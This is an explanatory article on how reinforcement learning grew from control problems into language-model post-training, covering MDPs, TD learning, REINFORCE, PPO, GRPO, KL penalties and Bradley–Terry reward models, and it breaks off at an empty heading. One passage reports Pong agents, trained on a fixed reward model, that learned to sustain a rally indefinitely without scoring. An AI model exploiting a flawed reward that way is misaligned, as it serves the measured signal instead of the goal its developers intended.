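# How reinforcement learning came to include language model training and reward design

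## What did reinforcement learning mean before language models?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns which actions to take from numerical scores of its behavior, rather than from examples of the right answer. It developed around control problems, such as balancing a pole, steering a robot or playing a board game. The term now also covers much of the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and researchers disagree about how well the older meaning fits this training.

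In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe reinforcement learning as finding out which action to take in each situation in order to collect as much numerical reward as possible. The two features they single out are that the learner has to find good actions by trying them, and that an action may affect the next reward, later situations and, through them, all later rewards. They also note that the name covers a kind of problem, the methods that solve it and the field that studies both, and warn that mixing up the problem with the methods leads to confusion.

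Reinforcement learning grew out of two older traditions, one in psychology and one in engineering. The idea of trial and error came from psychology. Edward Thorndike's "Law of Effect" of 1911 held that an animal tends to repeat a response that is followed by satisfaction. In the early 1960s Donald Michie applied that idea in a noughts-and-crosses player made of matchboxes, one for each position, with coloured beads inside for the possible moves. After each game, the operator added or removed beads in the boxes that had been used, depending on the result. The mathematics came from engineering, where Richard Bellman and others developed it in the 1950s for the optimal control of machines and processes. Chris Watkins combined the two traditions in 1989.

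### The formal problem

The agent is the learner and decision maker. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will, including the calculation of its reward. At each time step t, the agent observes a state Sₜ and takes an action Aₜ. The environment then returns a new state Sₜ₊₁ and a reward Rₜ₊₁, which is a single number. The agent's policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Many tasks consist of episodes, such as single games, and start afresh after each one.

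The agent's aim concerns the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A value function gives the expected return from a state s, written v(s), or from taking an action a in that state, written q(s, a), assuming the agent follows its policy from then on. Unlike reward, which measures immediate benefit, value measures what is good in the long run.

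A Markov decision process (MDP) puts these parts together as a tuple (S, A, P, R, γ): a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each next state, the expected rewards R(s, a), and the discount rate. The problem is to find the policy that maximises the expected return from the start of an episode,

J(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …].

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. In most RL problems, the agent has no access to the transition probabilities P or the reward function R and must learn from the transitions it experiences. If actions never affect later states, the problem is called a contextual bandit. RL also assumes that a single number can express the goal, which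 is known as the reward hypothesis.

### A corridor with three cells

In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 1 of a three-cell corridor and can step left or right. A step left from cell 1 leaves it in place. A step right from cell 3 takes it out of the corridor, ends the episode and gives a reward of 1. Every other step gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

A state's value depends on the policy the agent follows. An agent that always steps right from cell 1 collects its reward on the third step, and cells 1, 2 and 3 have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1. An agent that tosses a fair coin to choose each step takes longer on average to reach the reward, so the same cells have values of only about 0.43, 0.52 and 0.74.

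Suppose the coin-tossing agent happens to go right, left, right, right, right. It gets out on the fifth step, with a return of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Four of its choices helped and one wasted time, but it receives only four zeros and a 1. Working out which choices led to the 1 is the credit assignment problem, which Marvin Minsky described in 1961.

Exploration is a separate difficulty. If a second exit at the left end gives a reward of 0.2, an agent that tries this exit first and then repeats whatever has earned the most will keep collecting 0.2 and never find the policy worth 0.81. Sutton and Barto tested this kind of rule on 2,000 randomly generated slot machines with ten levers each. A rule that always pulled the lever with the highest average reward so far found the best lever on only about a third of the machines. It earned about 1 point per pull, when the best possible was about 1.55.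 A rule that chose at random one time in ten did better in the long run, although it kept wasting some pulls after it had found the best lever.

### Learning values

One family of methods learns to estimate values and then picks the actions that lead to high ones. Its central idea is temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate by means of the next estimate. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, the update is

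V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where V(s) is the current estimate and the step size α sets how far to move it. The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference error.

In the corridor with one exit, let every estimate start at 0, let α be 0.5, and let the agent walk straight out. The first two steps change nothing, since reward and estimates are all 0. On the last step the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so V(3) rises to 0.5. On the second walk, the step from cell 2 to cell 3 has an error of 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and V(2) rises to 0.225. News of the reward moves back one cell per walk:

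| After walk | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| Many | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

This is one approach to credit assignment. Cell 2 gets credit because it leads to cell 3, whether or not the current episode ends well.

A Monte Carlo method instead waits for the end of the episode and moves each estimate towards the return that actually followed. Here it would raise the estimates for all three cells after a single walk. Where chance plays a larger part, the drawback of waiting is that one lucky or unlucky ending shifts every estimate along the way. On a random walk over five states, Sutton and Barto found temporal-difference learning consistently more accurate than Monte Carlo methods. They report that it usually learns faster on tasks with randomness, though nobody had proved that it must.

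Watkins's Q-learning applies the same idea to action values. It moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. The agent can therefore learn about the best policy while it follows a more exploratory one.

### Adjusting the policy directly

The other family of methods adjusts the policy directly instead of deriving it from estimated values. The policy is a function with parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network, and these methods change θ in a direction that raises the expected return. That direction is hard to compute because the return depends on the environment, and the agent has no formula for the environment to differentiate.

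REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round this with an identity about logarithms. Let τ stand for a whole episode, P(τ) for its probability under the current policy and G(τ) for its return, and let ∇ denote the gradient with respect to θ. Then

∇J(θ) = ∇ Σ P(τ) G(τ) = Σ ∇P(τ) G(τ)

= Σ P(τ) ∇ln P(τ) G(τ), because ∇ln P = ∇P / P

= E[G(τ) × Σ ∇ln π(Aₜ | Sₜ)].

The sums in the first two lines run over all possible episodes, and the sum in the last line runs over the steps of one episode. P(τ) is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's, so its logarithm is a sum. The environment's terms in that sum do not depend on θ, so their gradients are zero, which gives the last line. The result is an average, which the agent can estimate by running an episode and recording the return. It then makes each action it took more probable in proportion to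 that return. The reward can come from any source as long as it is a number.

In the corridor, a single parameter θ can set the probability of stepping right in every cell, through the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 the probability is 0.5, and ∇ln π is +0.5 for a step right and −0.5 for a step left. A straight three-step walk out has a return of 0.81, so the gradient estimate is 0.81 × 1.5 = 1.215. With a step size of 0.1, θ rises to about 0.12 and the probability of stepping right to 0.53. The five-step episode with one step back gives 0.656 × (2 − 0.5), or about 0.98, which also favours stepping right, but less strongly. Within that episode, the mistaken step left received the same credit as the good steps. REINFORCE can be slow because it distinguishes good steps from bad ones only by averaging over many episodes.

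A common remedy for noisy gradient estimates is to subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from each episode's return. Training then makes an episode's actions more likely if its return was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. This can greatly reduce the noise, and it does not change the expected gradient as long as the baseline does not depend on the action. Actor–critic methods refine this approach by training a value function alongside the policy and using its estimates to evaluate each step.

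Sutton and Barto use a three-cell corridor to show an advantage of adjusting a policy directly. All three cells look the same to the agent, each step gives a reward of −1, and the effects of the two actions, left and right, are reversed in the middle cell. A value-based agent that takes its preferred action 95% of the time scores worse than −44 whichever direction it prefers. The best policy chooses right with a probability of about 0.59 and scores about −11.6. REINFORCE can approach that probability, but the value-based rule has no natural way to represent it.

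### Scores and right answers

Both families learn from what Sutton and Barto call evaluative feedback, which indicates how good the chosen action was but not whether another would have been better. Supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with the answers attached, is based on instructive feedback, which gives the correct action regardless of what the learner did. In cell 2 of the corridor, an instructor would answer "right" every time, whereas the environment only ever returns a reward of 0.

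In 1964, Widrow and Smith trained a controller to balance a pole using a teacher who could already do it. In 1968, Michie and Chambers trained a controller for the same task with only a failure signal, given when the pole fell or the cart ran off its track, so their controller had to discover how to balance the pole. Students are still introduced to RL through this distinction. *Multi-arm Bandits* (2026), a set of McGill University course slides, describes RL as trial and error "with only evaluative feedback".

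*An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) presents supervised learning as a special case of reinforcement learning in which every episode lasts one step and the best action is given. Jaeger and Geiger trained an image classifier by Q-learning, with a reward of 1 for the correct label and 0 otherwise. It reached 95.4% accuracy, against 95.1% for the usual supervised method. Each image's label already determined the reward for all ten possible answers, so the classifier did not need to explore. The experiment shows that an RL method can run on a supervised problem, which is a good reason to heed the textbook's warning about keeping the two apart.

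### Atari and Go

For much of the public in the 2010s, RL meant machines that played games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, combined Q-learning with a deep neural network. Their system, DQN, estimated the value of each joystick action from the screen's pixels. In a larger 2015 study, the team trained a separate network on each of 49 games, using the same design and settings. The state was the last four frames, since a single frame does not show which way a ball is moving. The reward was +1 when the score rose and −1 when it fell.

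After the equivalent of 38 days of play per game, DQN outscored a professional games tester on 22 games and reached at least 75% of the tester's score on 29. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, which requires planning far ahead, it did about as well as random play. *Learning to Play* (2026), an account of RL in games, still describes learning a policy from raw pixels as a major achievement.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, became the standard example of reinforcement learning. The team first used supervised learning to train a policy network to predict the moves in a database of nearly 30 million human expert moves. A copy of that network then played against its own earlier versions, and a REINFORCE-type policy-gradient method adjusted it using a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. The adjusted network beat the original in more than 80% of their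 games. The team used games that the adjusted network played against itself to train a value network, which estimated who would win from a given position.

During a match, AlphaGo also searched ahead through possible continuations. The network trained only to imitate humans proposed moves, and the value network helped judge the resulting positions. The program beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 and, in March 2016, beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1. RL's most famous success therefore combined imitation, reward and search. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play, used no human games and became stronger than AlphaGo.

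### From predicting text to post-training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training. The model reads a huge collection of text and adjusts its weights to make each actual next token more probable. The usual penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so the penalty is about 1.39 if p was 0.25 and 0.69 if p was 0.5. This is instructive feedback because the text supplies the correct token. Pretraining produces fluent prose, but Jaeger and Geiger point out that after this stage a model such as GPT-3 had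 not been trained to give helpful or honest answers.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same penalty to different text. Developers collect prompts with good responses, often written by people, and train the model to reproduce the responses. SFT corresponds to AlphaGo's first stage, which imitated experts, and has the same limit, because the model learns from the collected responses and gets no score for its own.

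Post-training is what developers do to a model after pretraining, and it includes both SFT and training against a reward. Jaeger and Geiger explain that developers use a reward because no formula connects the words of an answer to the rank people give it, so ordinary supervised training has nothing to differentiate. RL methods don't need such a formula, only a number for each answer.

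## How is language model training written as a reinforcement learning problem?

When developers train a language model on a reward, the model is the policy, and they have to decide what counts as a state and what counts as an action. They can treat each token as an action, which makes the problem a Markov decision process, or treat the whole response as one action, which makes it a contextual bandit.

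### Every token as an action

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) defines the token-level MDP as a tuple (S, A, f, r, ρ₀). Each state in S is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The set of actions, A, is the model's vocabulary. The transition function f appends the chosen token to the current state. The reward function is r, and ρ₀ is the distribution of starting prompts. An episode ends when the model generates a special end token.

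Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 6?" The model generates "10", so the next state is the question followed by "10". The model then generates "2" and the end token. A checker finds that "102" matches the stored answer and returns a reward of 1 for the last action. The earlier actions receive a reward of 0.

This MDP is unusually simple, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. The state also contains the full history, so the Markov condition holds automatically. Developers normally set the discount rate γ to 1. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the reward applies to the whole response, so discounting would give earlier tokens less credit for no good reason.

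### The whole response as one action

In the bandit version, the prompt x is the context and the complete response y is the action. The model acts once, receives a reward r(x, y), and the episode ends. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that this version needs no state space or transition function. The main appeal of the bandit version is that the learner has no environment dynamics to explore.

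When each whole response counts as one action, the set of actions is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Simple bandit methods keep an average reward for each action, such as each lever of a slot machine, but no program could do this for so many responses. A language model doesn't need to, because it produces all its responses from the same weights, so an update after one response also changes the probabilities of many others.

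### Why the two versions agree

A model's probability for a response of n tokens is the product of its probabilities for the tokens:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

If the model gives "10" a probability of 0.5 after the question, "2" a probability of 0.8 after that, and the end token a probability of 1, then the response "102" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so ln π(y | x) = Σ ln π(yₜ | sₜ), where sₜ is the text before token t.

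Now let the only reward be r(x, y) at the end, with no discounting. The return from every token onwards is then r(x, y) as well. Applying REINFORCE, the policy-gradient method described earlier, to the tokens gives

E[Σ r(x, y) ∇ln π(yₜ | sₜ)] = E[r(x, y) ∇ln π(y | x)].

The right-hand side is REINFORCE applied to the bandit. A given response with a given reward changes the weights in the same way, whichever version the developer had in mind.

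Because the transitions are deterministic, the prompt x and the response y fix everything that happened in the episode. Even if some tokens earned their own rewards, the total would still depend only on x and y, and a bandit could use that total as its reward. Because the only reward comes at the end, the token-level version has no extra information about which tokens deserve credit. If a grader scored each line of a proof, the token-level version would keep the separate scores that the bandit version adds together. The equivalence between the two versions fails when something outside the model also affects the text, as when a multi-step agent reads the results of a web search.

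Researchers still disagree about whether the bandit or token-level version better describes language model training. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) attributes a common misconception to the token-level objective looking identical to the general RL objective. After working through the gradient, it concludes that training on human preferences is a simplified problem in which no action affects the next state. That is right if an action is a whole response, but each token changes the text that the model continues. *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) argues instead that the bandit version fails to capture how a model generates text one token at a time, and that rewards for individual tokens have advantages.

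Developers commonly mix the two formulations. They learn a reward for complete responses, as in a bandit problem, and then optimise token by token, which Rafailov and colleagues call an "interesting contradiction". This can work because of the equality above. The choice of formulation still affects which algorithms can be used, because a method that estimates a value at every token needs the token-level version.

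### How the textbook classifies bandits

Sutton and Barto's textbook does not support excluding this training from reinforcement learning altogether because it is "only a bandit." The textbook covers contextual bandits under the name "associative search" and places them between the simple bandit and the full reinforcement learning problem. The learner needs a policy that chooses different actions in different situations, as in the full problem, but each action affects only the immediate reward, as in the simple bandit.

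One of the book's exercises shows how much context can matter. A machine has two levers. Half the time, the first lever pays 0.1 on average and the second pays 0.2. The other half, they pay 0.9 and 0.8. Either lever averages 0.5 for a player who cannot tell which case applies, but a player who can tell will average 0.55 by pulling the second lever in the first case and the first lever in the second.

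Barto and Anandan called these one-step tasks "associative reinforcement learning" in 1985, but Sutton and Barto now prefer to keep that term for the full problem, in which the consequences of actions unfold over time. It is therefore fair to object that preference training is "only a bandit" when someone claims that it involves the full problem. But that is a weak reason to exclude it from reinforcement learning altogether, since Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on the subject has a chapter on bandits.

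### The objective and its KL penalty

Developers who train on human preferences often take the reward from a reward model, a network that predicts which responses people prefer. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, warn that optimising such a reward without restraint makes the model's text less coherent. The standard objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a fixed copy of the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning:

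J(θ) = E[r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))].

The expectation is over prompts from the training set and responses from the current model, π. The reference model is π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If a response has a probability of 0.4 under the current model and 0.1 under the reference model, the logarithm is ln 4, or about 1.39. With β = 0.1, the penalty lowers the reward by about 0.14.

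For any prompt, this objective has an exact best policy:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model answers a question correctly a quarter of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 1, the best policy is correct about 48% of the time. With β = 0.1, it is correct more than 99.9% of the time. No value of β gives any probability to a response that the reference model could never produce.

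In the token-level version, the logarithm splits into one term per token. Each token then has its own small penalty or bonus, and the end token also receives r(x, y). The rewards before the end are no longer zero, but the total over all tokens is the same as in the bandit.

### Proximal policy optimisation

Most early work on RLHF used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), as did the training of ChatGPT, by most accounts. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI developed it for simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). Plain REINFORCE uses each batch of experience for one update, whereas PPO makes several, which saves sampling time. But after a few updates the policy may differ so much from the one that generated the batch that the old results are a poor guide.

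When PPO trains a language model, each round begins by saving the current policy as π_old. The program samples responses from this policy, scores them with the reward model and subtracts the KL penalties. It then computes an advantage for every token, which measures how much better the outcome was than expected at that point.

The expectation comes from a value network, a second language model that predicts the return from each partial response. Suppose a three-token response earns a reward of 1, ignoring the KL penalty, and the value network predicts 0.25, 0.6 and 0.9 before the first, second and third tokens. Subtracting each prediction from the return gives advantages of 0.75, 0.4 and 0.1. Another choice is the temporal-difference error, which here is the rise from each prediction to the next, or from the last prediction to the reward, giving 0.35, 0.3 and 0.1. PPO normally uses generalised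 advantage estimation, which blends the two using a setting called λ. Setting λ to 1 gives the first set of numbers, and setting it to 0 gives the second. Lowering λ reduces noise but makes the advantages depend more on the value network's predictions, which may be wrong.

To reuse the batch, PPO compares each token's probability now with its probability when the program sampled it:

ρₜ = π(yₜ | sₜ) / π_old(yₜ | sₜ).

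It then maximises the average over tokens of

min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aₜ),

where Aₜ is the advantage and "clip" forces the ratio into the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Schulman and colleagues suggest ε = 0.2, for a range of 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose a token has an advantage of +1 and had a probability of 0.10 when sampled. As training raises that probability to 0.12, the objective rises from 1 to 1.2. Above 0.12 the objective is flat, so it provides no gradient to raise the probability further. If the advantage is instead −1 and the probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.15, the unclipped term is −1.5 and the clipped term is −1.2. The objective uses the smaller value, −1.5, so the gradient still pushes the probability down. Clipping therefore stops an update only when the probability has already moved far enough in the right direction. A separate loss trains the value network to reduce the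 squared error between its predictions and the returns.

Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without clipping. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, but that penalty measured distance from π_old, not from a fixed reference model. On 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average reward over all of training on 30, while another algorithm, ACER, had the highest reward at the end of training on 28. The robot policies were small networks that started from random weights, so these tests of clipping were very different from fine-tuning a large language model.

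PPO also uses a lot of memory, because training a language model with it can require four models to be loaded at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network.

### Group relative policy optimisation

The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024 to avoid the cost of the value network, which is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt and judges each one against the rest. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

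Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where "std" is the standard deviation.

Suppose the model answers a mathematics problem four times and gets it right once, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. The correct response is 0.75 above the mean, and each wrong response is 0.25 below it. The average squared distance from the mean is (0.5625 + 3 × 0.0625)/4 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Dividing each response's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives the GRPO advantages in the table. The last column shows the advantages for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a close relative of GRPO that subtracts the average reward of the other three responses without dividing by the standard deviation.

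| Response | Reward | Distance from mean | GRPO advantage | RLOO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 | +1 |
| 2 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.33 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.33 |
| 4 (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

GRPO gives every token in a response that response's advantage. It then applies PPO's ratio and clipping, and subtracts the KL penalty as a separate term in the objective instead of deducting it from the reward. On the first update every ratio is 1, so training makes the tokens of the correct response more likely with a weight of 1.73 and those of each wrong response less likely with a weight of 0.58. If the correct response contains a false step that the model later repaired, the tokens in that step also get a weight of +1.73. GRPO thus optimises token by token but assigns credit to whole responses, as a bandit method does. It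 also trains on wrong responses, which distinguishes it, at least in theory, from fine-tuning on a filtered set of correct ones.

When all four responses are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is 0. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that such a group produces no gradient except from the KL term. Its training program collects samples with non-zero advantages and updates the model only when it has enough of them. Such groups are common on hard tasks. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will get every response wrong in 96% of groups of four and 85% of groups of sixteen.

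Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to prompts on which the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. A single success in four attempts has an advantage of 1.73, while a single success in sixteen has an advantage of 3.87. Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant by Liu and colleagues, removes the division to correct this imbalance. Lambert observes that this correction has a drawback, because rare successes on hard problems may be what the model most needs to learn from.

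Response length causes another imbalance. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens within each response before averaging over the responses, so each token in a wrong 1,000-token response gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 100-token response. Lambert warns that such biases can make a model's reasoning too long. Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed length instead of the response's own, and another variant, DAPO, gives every token in the batch equal weight.

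*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes a large training run in which each update used 512 responses, 16 for each of 32 questions. To save time, DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at once and divided them among 16 updates, so the last update used responses from a policy 15 updates old. The KL coefficient β was only 0.001, and the team replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 updates. In the first RL stage for R1, the team set ε to 10, which lets a ratio rise to 11. The corresponding lower limit of −9 has no effect because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. According to the report, a low ε cuts off the gradient for many tokens, and a high one can make training unstable.

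### Reinforcement learning for text before 2022

Researchers had trained text generators with rewards for years before this. In 2015 Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues used REINFORCE to train networks for translation, summarisation and image captioning. Ordinary training penalises a network one word at a time, but developers judge the finished sentence, often by an automatic score that counts how many words and phrases it shares with a human version. The team used such scores as the reward. They first trained the networks to imitate human text, because choosing randomly among thousands of words at every step would almost never produce a good sentence. By 2017 several groups were also treating translation as a bandit problem, with one reward for each complete translation.

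It was less clear whether the rewards caused the improvements. In 2019 Leshem Choshen and colleagues replaced the reward in a translation system with a constant, which carries no information about quality, and the scores improved nearly as much. They concluded that RL might have raised the scores by generally sharpening the model's probabilities, and that it was likely to help only where the model was already close to the correct translation.

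In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?* (2022), Rajkumar Ramamurthy and colleagues compared RL with supervised methods on a set of text-generation tasks, starting from pretrained models such as GPT-2 and T5. The RL methods generally matched human preferences better, although the size of the vocabulary could make training unstable.

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that the earlier failures came largely from weak starting points. On this account, the RL algorithm changed less than the model it started from. After pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, a language model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. The number of possible actions is unchanged, but the model is likely to try only a few of them, so the gradient estimates are less noisy. A capable model also receives rewards more often. If it solves a problem a quarter of the time, four attempts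 will include at least one success in 68% of cases, whereas a network that succeeds once in a million attempts will almost never receive a reward to learn from.

### "Back to Basics"

If a pretrained model makes the problem easier, training may not need all of PPO's safeguards. Ahmadian and colleagues, most of them at Cohere, tested this idea in 2024 on summaries of online posts and on dialogues about helpful and harmless behavior. They fine-tuned two models, Pythia and Llama, each with about 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared their outputs with reference responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

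| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Policy gradient with each token as an action | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with the response as one action | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO with four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The two middle rows are the most relevant to the choice between an MDP and a bandit. Treating each token as an action brought no benefit in any of the three tests. PPO's clipping affected less than 5% of the loss in an average batch, and switching it off did no harm. Of the λ values tested, λ = 1 gave the best result, though it reduces noise the least.

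How far PPO fell behind is harder to interpret. The second method in the table is close to PPO with λ = 1 and no clipping, yet it scored 20 points higher on the Llama dialogues. PPO is known to be sensitive to its settings, so some of that gap may come from tuning. RLOO also benefited from using several responses per prompt. The experiment was good evidence that simple methods were enough for short responses and learned preference rewards, but it did not include the long reasoning problems that soon became the main use of RL.

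### Training recipes in 2026

Openly documented recipes in 2026 still rely on policy gradients. GRPO and its variants are especially popular for training models to reason, where an automatic checker often supplies the reward. The leading American laboratories publish few details of their algorithms, so their recipes may differ. Many of the methods Lambert describes omit the value network, as "Back to Basics" recommended. Many developers have also dropped the KL penalty when they train on checkable answers.

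Language model training still uses the probability ratio and some form of clipping, largely because many systems generate responses on one group of processors while another group updates the weights. A reasoning model may generate 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more for one answer, and waiting for the slowest answer in every batch would leave most processors idle. Because the two groups work at the same time, the responses come from slightly outdated versions of the model, and the program has to correct for the difference. Even with identical weights, the generation and training software can compute slightly different probabilities. A common correction, truncated importance sampling, multiplies the gradient by the ratio of the two probabilities but caps that ratio at a fixed maximum.

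Newer algorithms mostly change how training handles these ratios. In a long response, a few tokens can have extreme ratios, and PPO's clipping may remove their gradients even if they mark an important step in the reasoning. Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) uses one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. If four tokens have ratios of 1, 1, 1 and 2 and a positive advantage, PPO with ε = 0.2 ignores the last token. The geometric mean is about 1.19, so GSPO would keep all four with the same limits. CISPO instead weights each token's gradient by its ratio and limits that weight, so every token still contributes. Both algorithms came from organisations that train very large models in which only some of the weights are active for each token. Token ratios are especially unstable in these models. GSPO brings the algorithm closer to the bandit version, since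 it treats the response as a unit when assigning the reward and correcting for outdated data.

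## How do people's preferences become a reward?

People are too slow to score every response that RL training generates, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements, train a reward model to predict them, and use that model to score the other responses.

### Comparisons instead of scores

Raters usually compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. This is because people find it hard to give consistent scores, even though a mark out of ten might seem more informative. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that consistent comparisons were much easier to obtain than consistent scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) had the same experience with text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, and their tests on artificial tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful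 as scores.

Comparisons can work better than scores even when the scores contain no errors. In one test, Christiano and colleagues had a program supply either perfect comparisons or the true scores. On simulated robots, the comparisons worked much better, probably because the true scores varied widely in size. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rest on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a hidden score, r(x, y), and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

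P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

The symbol ≻ means "beats". In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings similarly predicts how often one will beat the other.

Developers usually build the reward model from a language model, replacing the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, the loss is

−ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

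where y_w is the response the rater chose and y_l is the other one.

| Reward gap | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring response | Loss if the rater agrees | Loss if the rater disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Suppose raters choose the first of two responses three times out of four. The average loss is lowest when the model predicts a 75% chance of that choice, which requires the first response's reward to be ln 3, or about 1.10, higher than the second's. The gap between the rewards therefore reflects how often people prefer a response, not how strongly. If two responses differ only by a missing comma and every rater prefers the corrected one, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. That gap may end up larger than the gap for a serious difference that raters disagree about.

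Comparisons also don't determine where zero lies on the scale. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the gaps between scores unchanged, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean the response is good. Developers set the zero point by convention, for example by making human-written responses average 0. The choice of zero rarely matters in training, because subtracting a baseline removes any constant added to the scores.

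The more important assumption is that all raters share one consistent scale. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, each pair's scores differ by 1. A and C then differ by 2, so the model must predict that A beats C 88% of the time. The model also treats disagreement between raters as random noise around a common score, even when two groups of people want different things.

### Robots and Atari games

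Christiano and colleagues, working at OpenAI and DeepMind, used this method to train agents that never received the true reward. Raters watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip, usually within five seconds. A clip's score was the sum of the rewards the model predicted for each step, so the model had to learn which moments made a clip better. Meanwhile, a policy-gradient method trained the agent on the predicted rewards, and raters compared new clips of its latest behavior.

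On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task did nearly as well as ordinary RL with the true reward. On seven Atari games, the team used 5,500 comparisons per game. The agents learned a good deal on most of the games and matched or beat ordinary RL on some, but on *Q\*bert* the agent never got past the first level. Each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The robot results with human raters came from a single run per task, and one of the researchers supplied the comparisons for two of the eight tasks.

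The team also used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task that had no reward function. A person can recognise a backflip without being able to demonstrate one by controlling the robot's joints or write a formula for it.

When the team collected all the comparisons at the start, the agents performed poorly. In *Pong*, some learned not to lose points but never learned to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips, and no new comparisons corrected it as the agent's behavior changed.

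### Summaries and instructions

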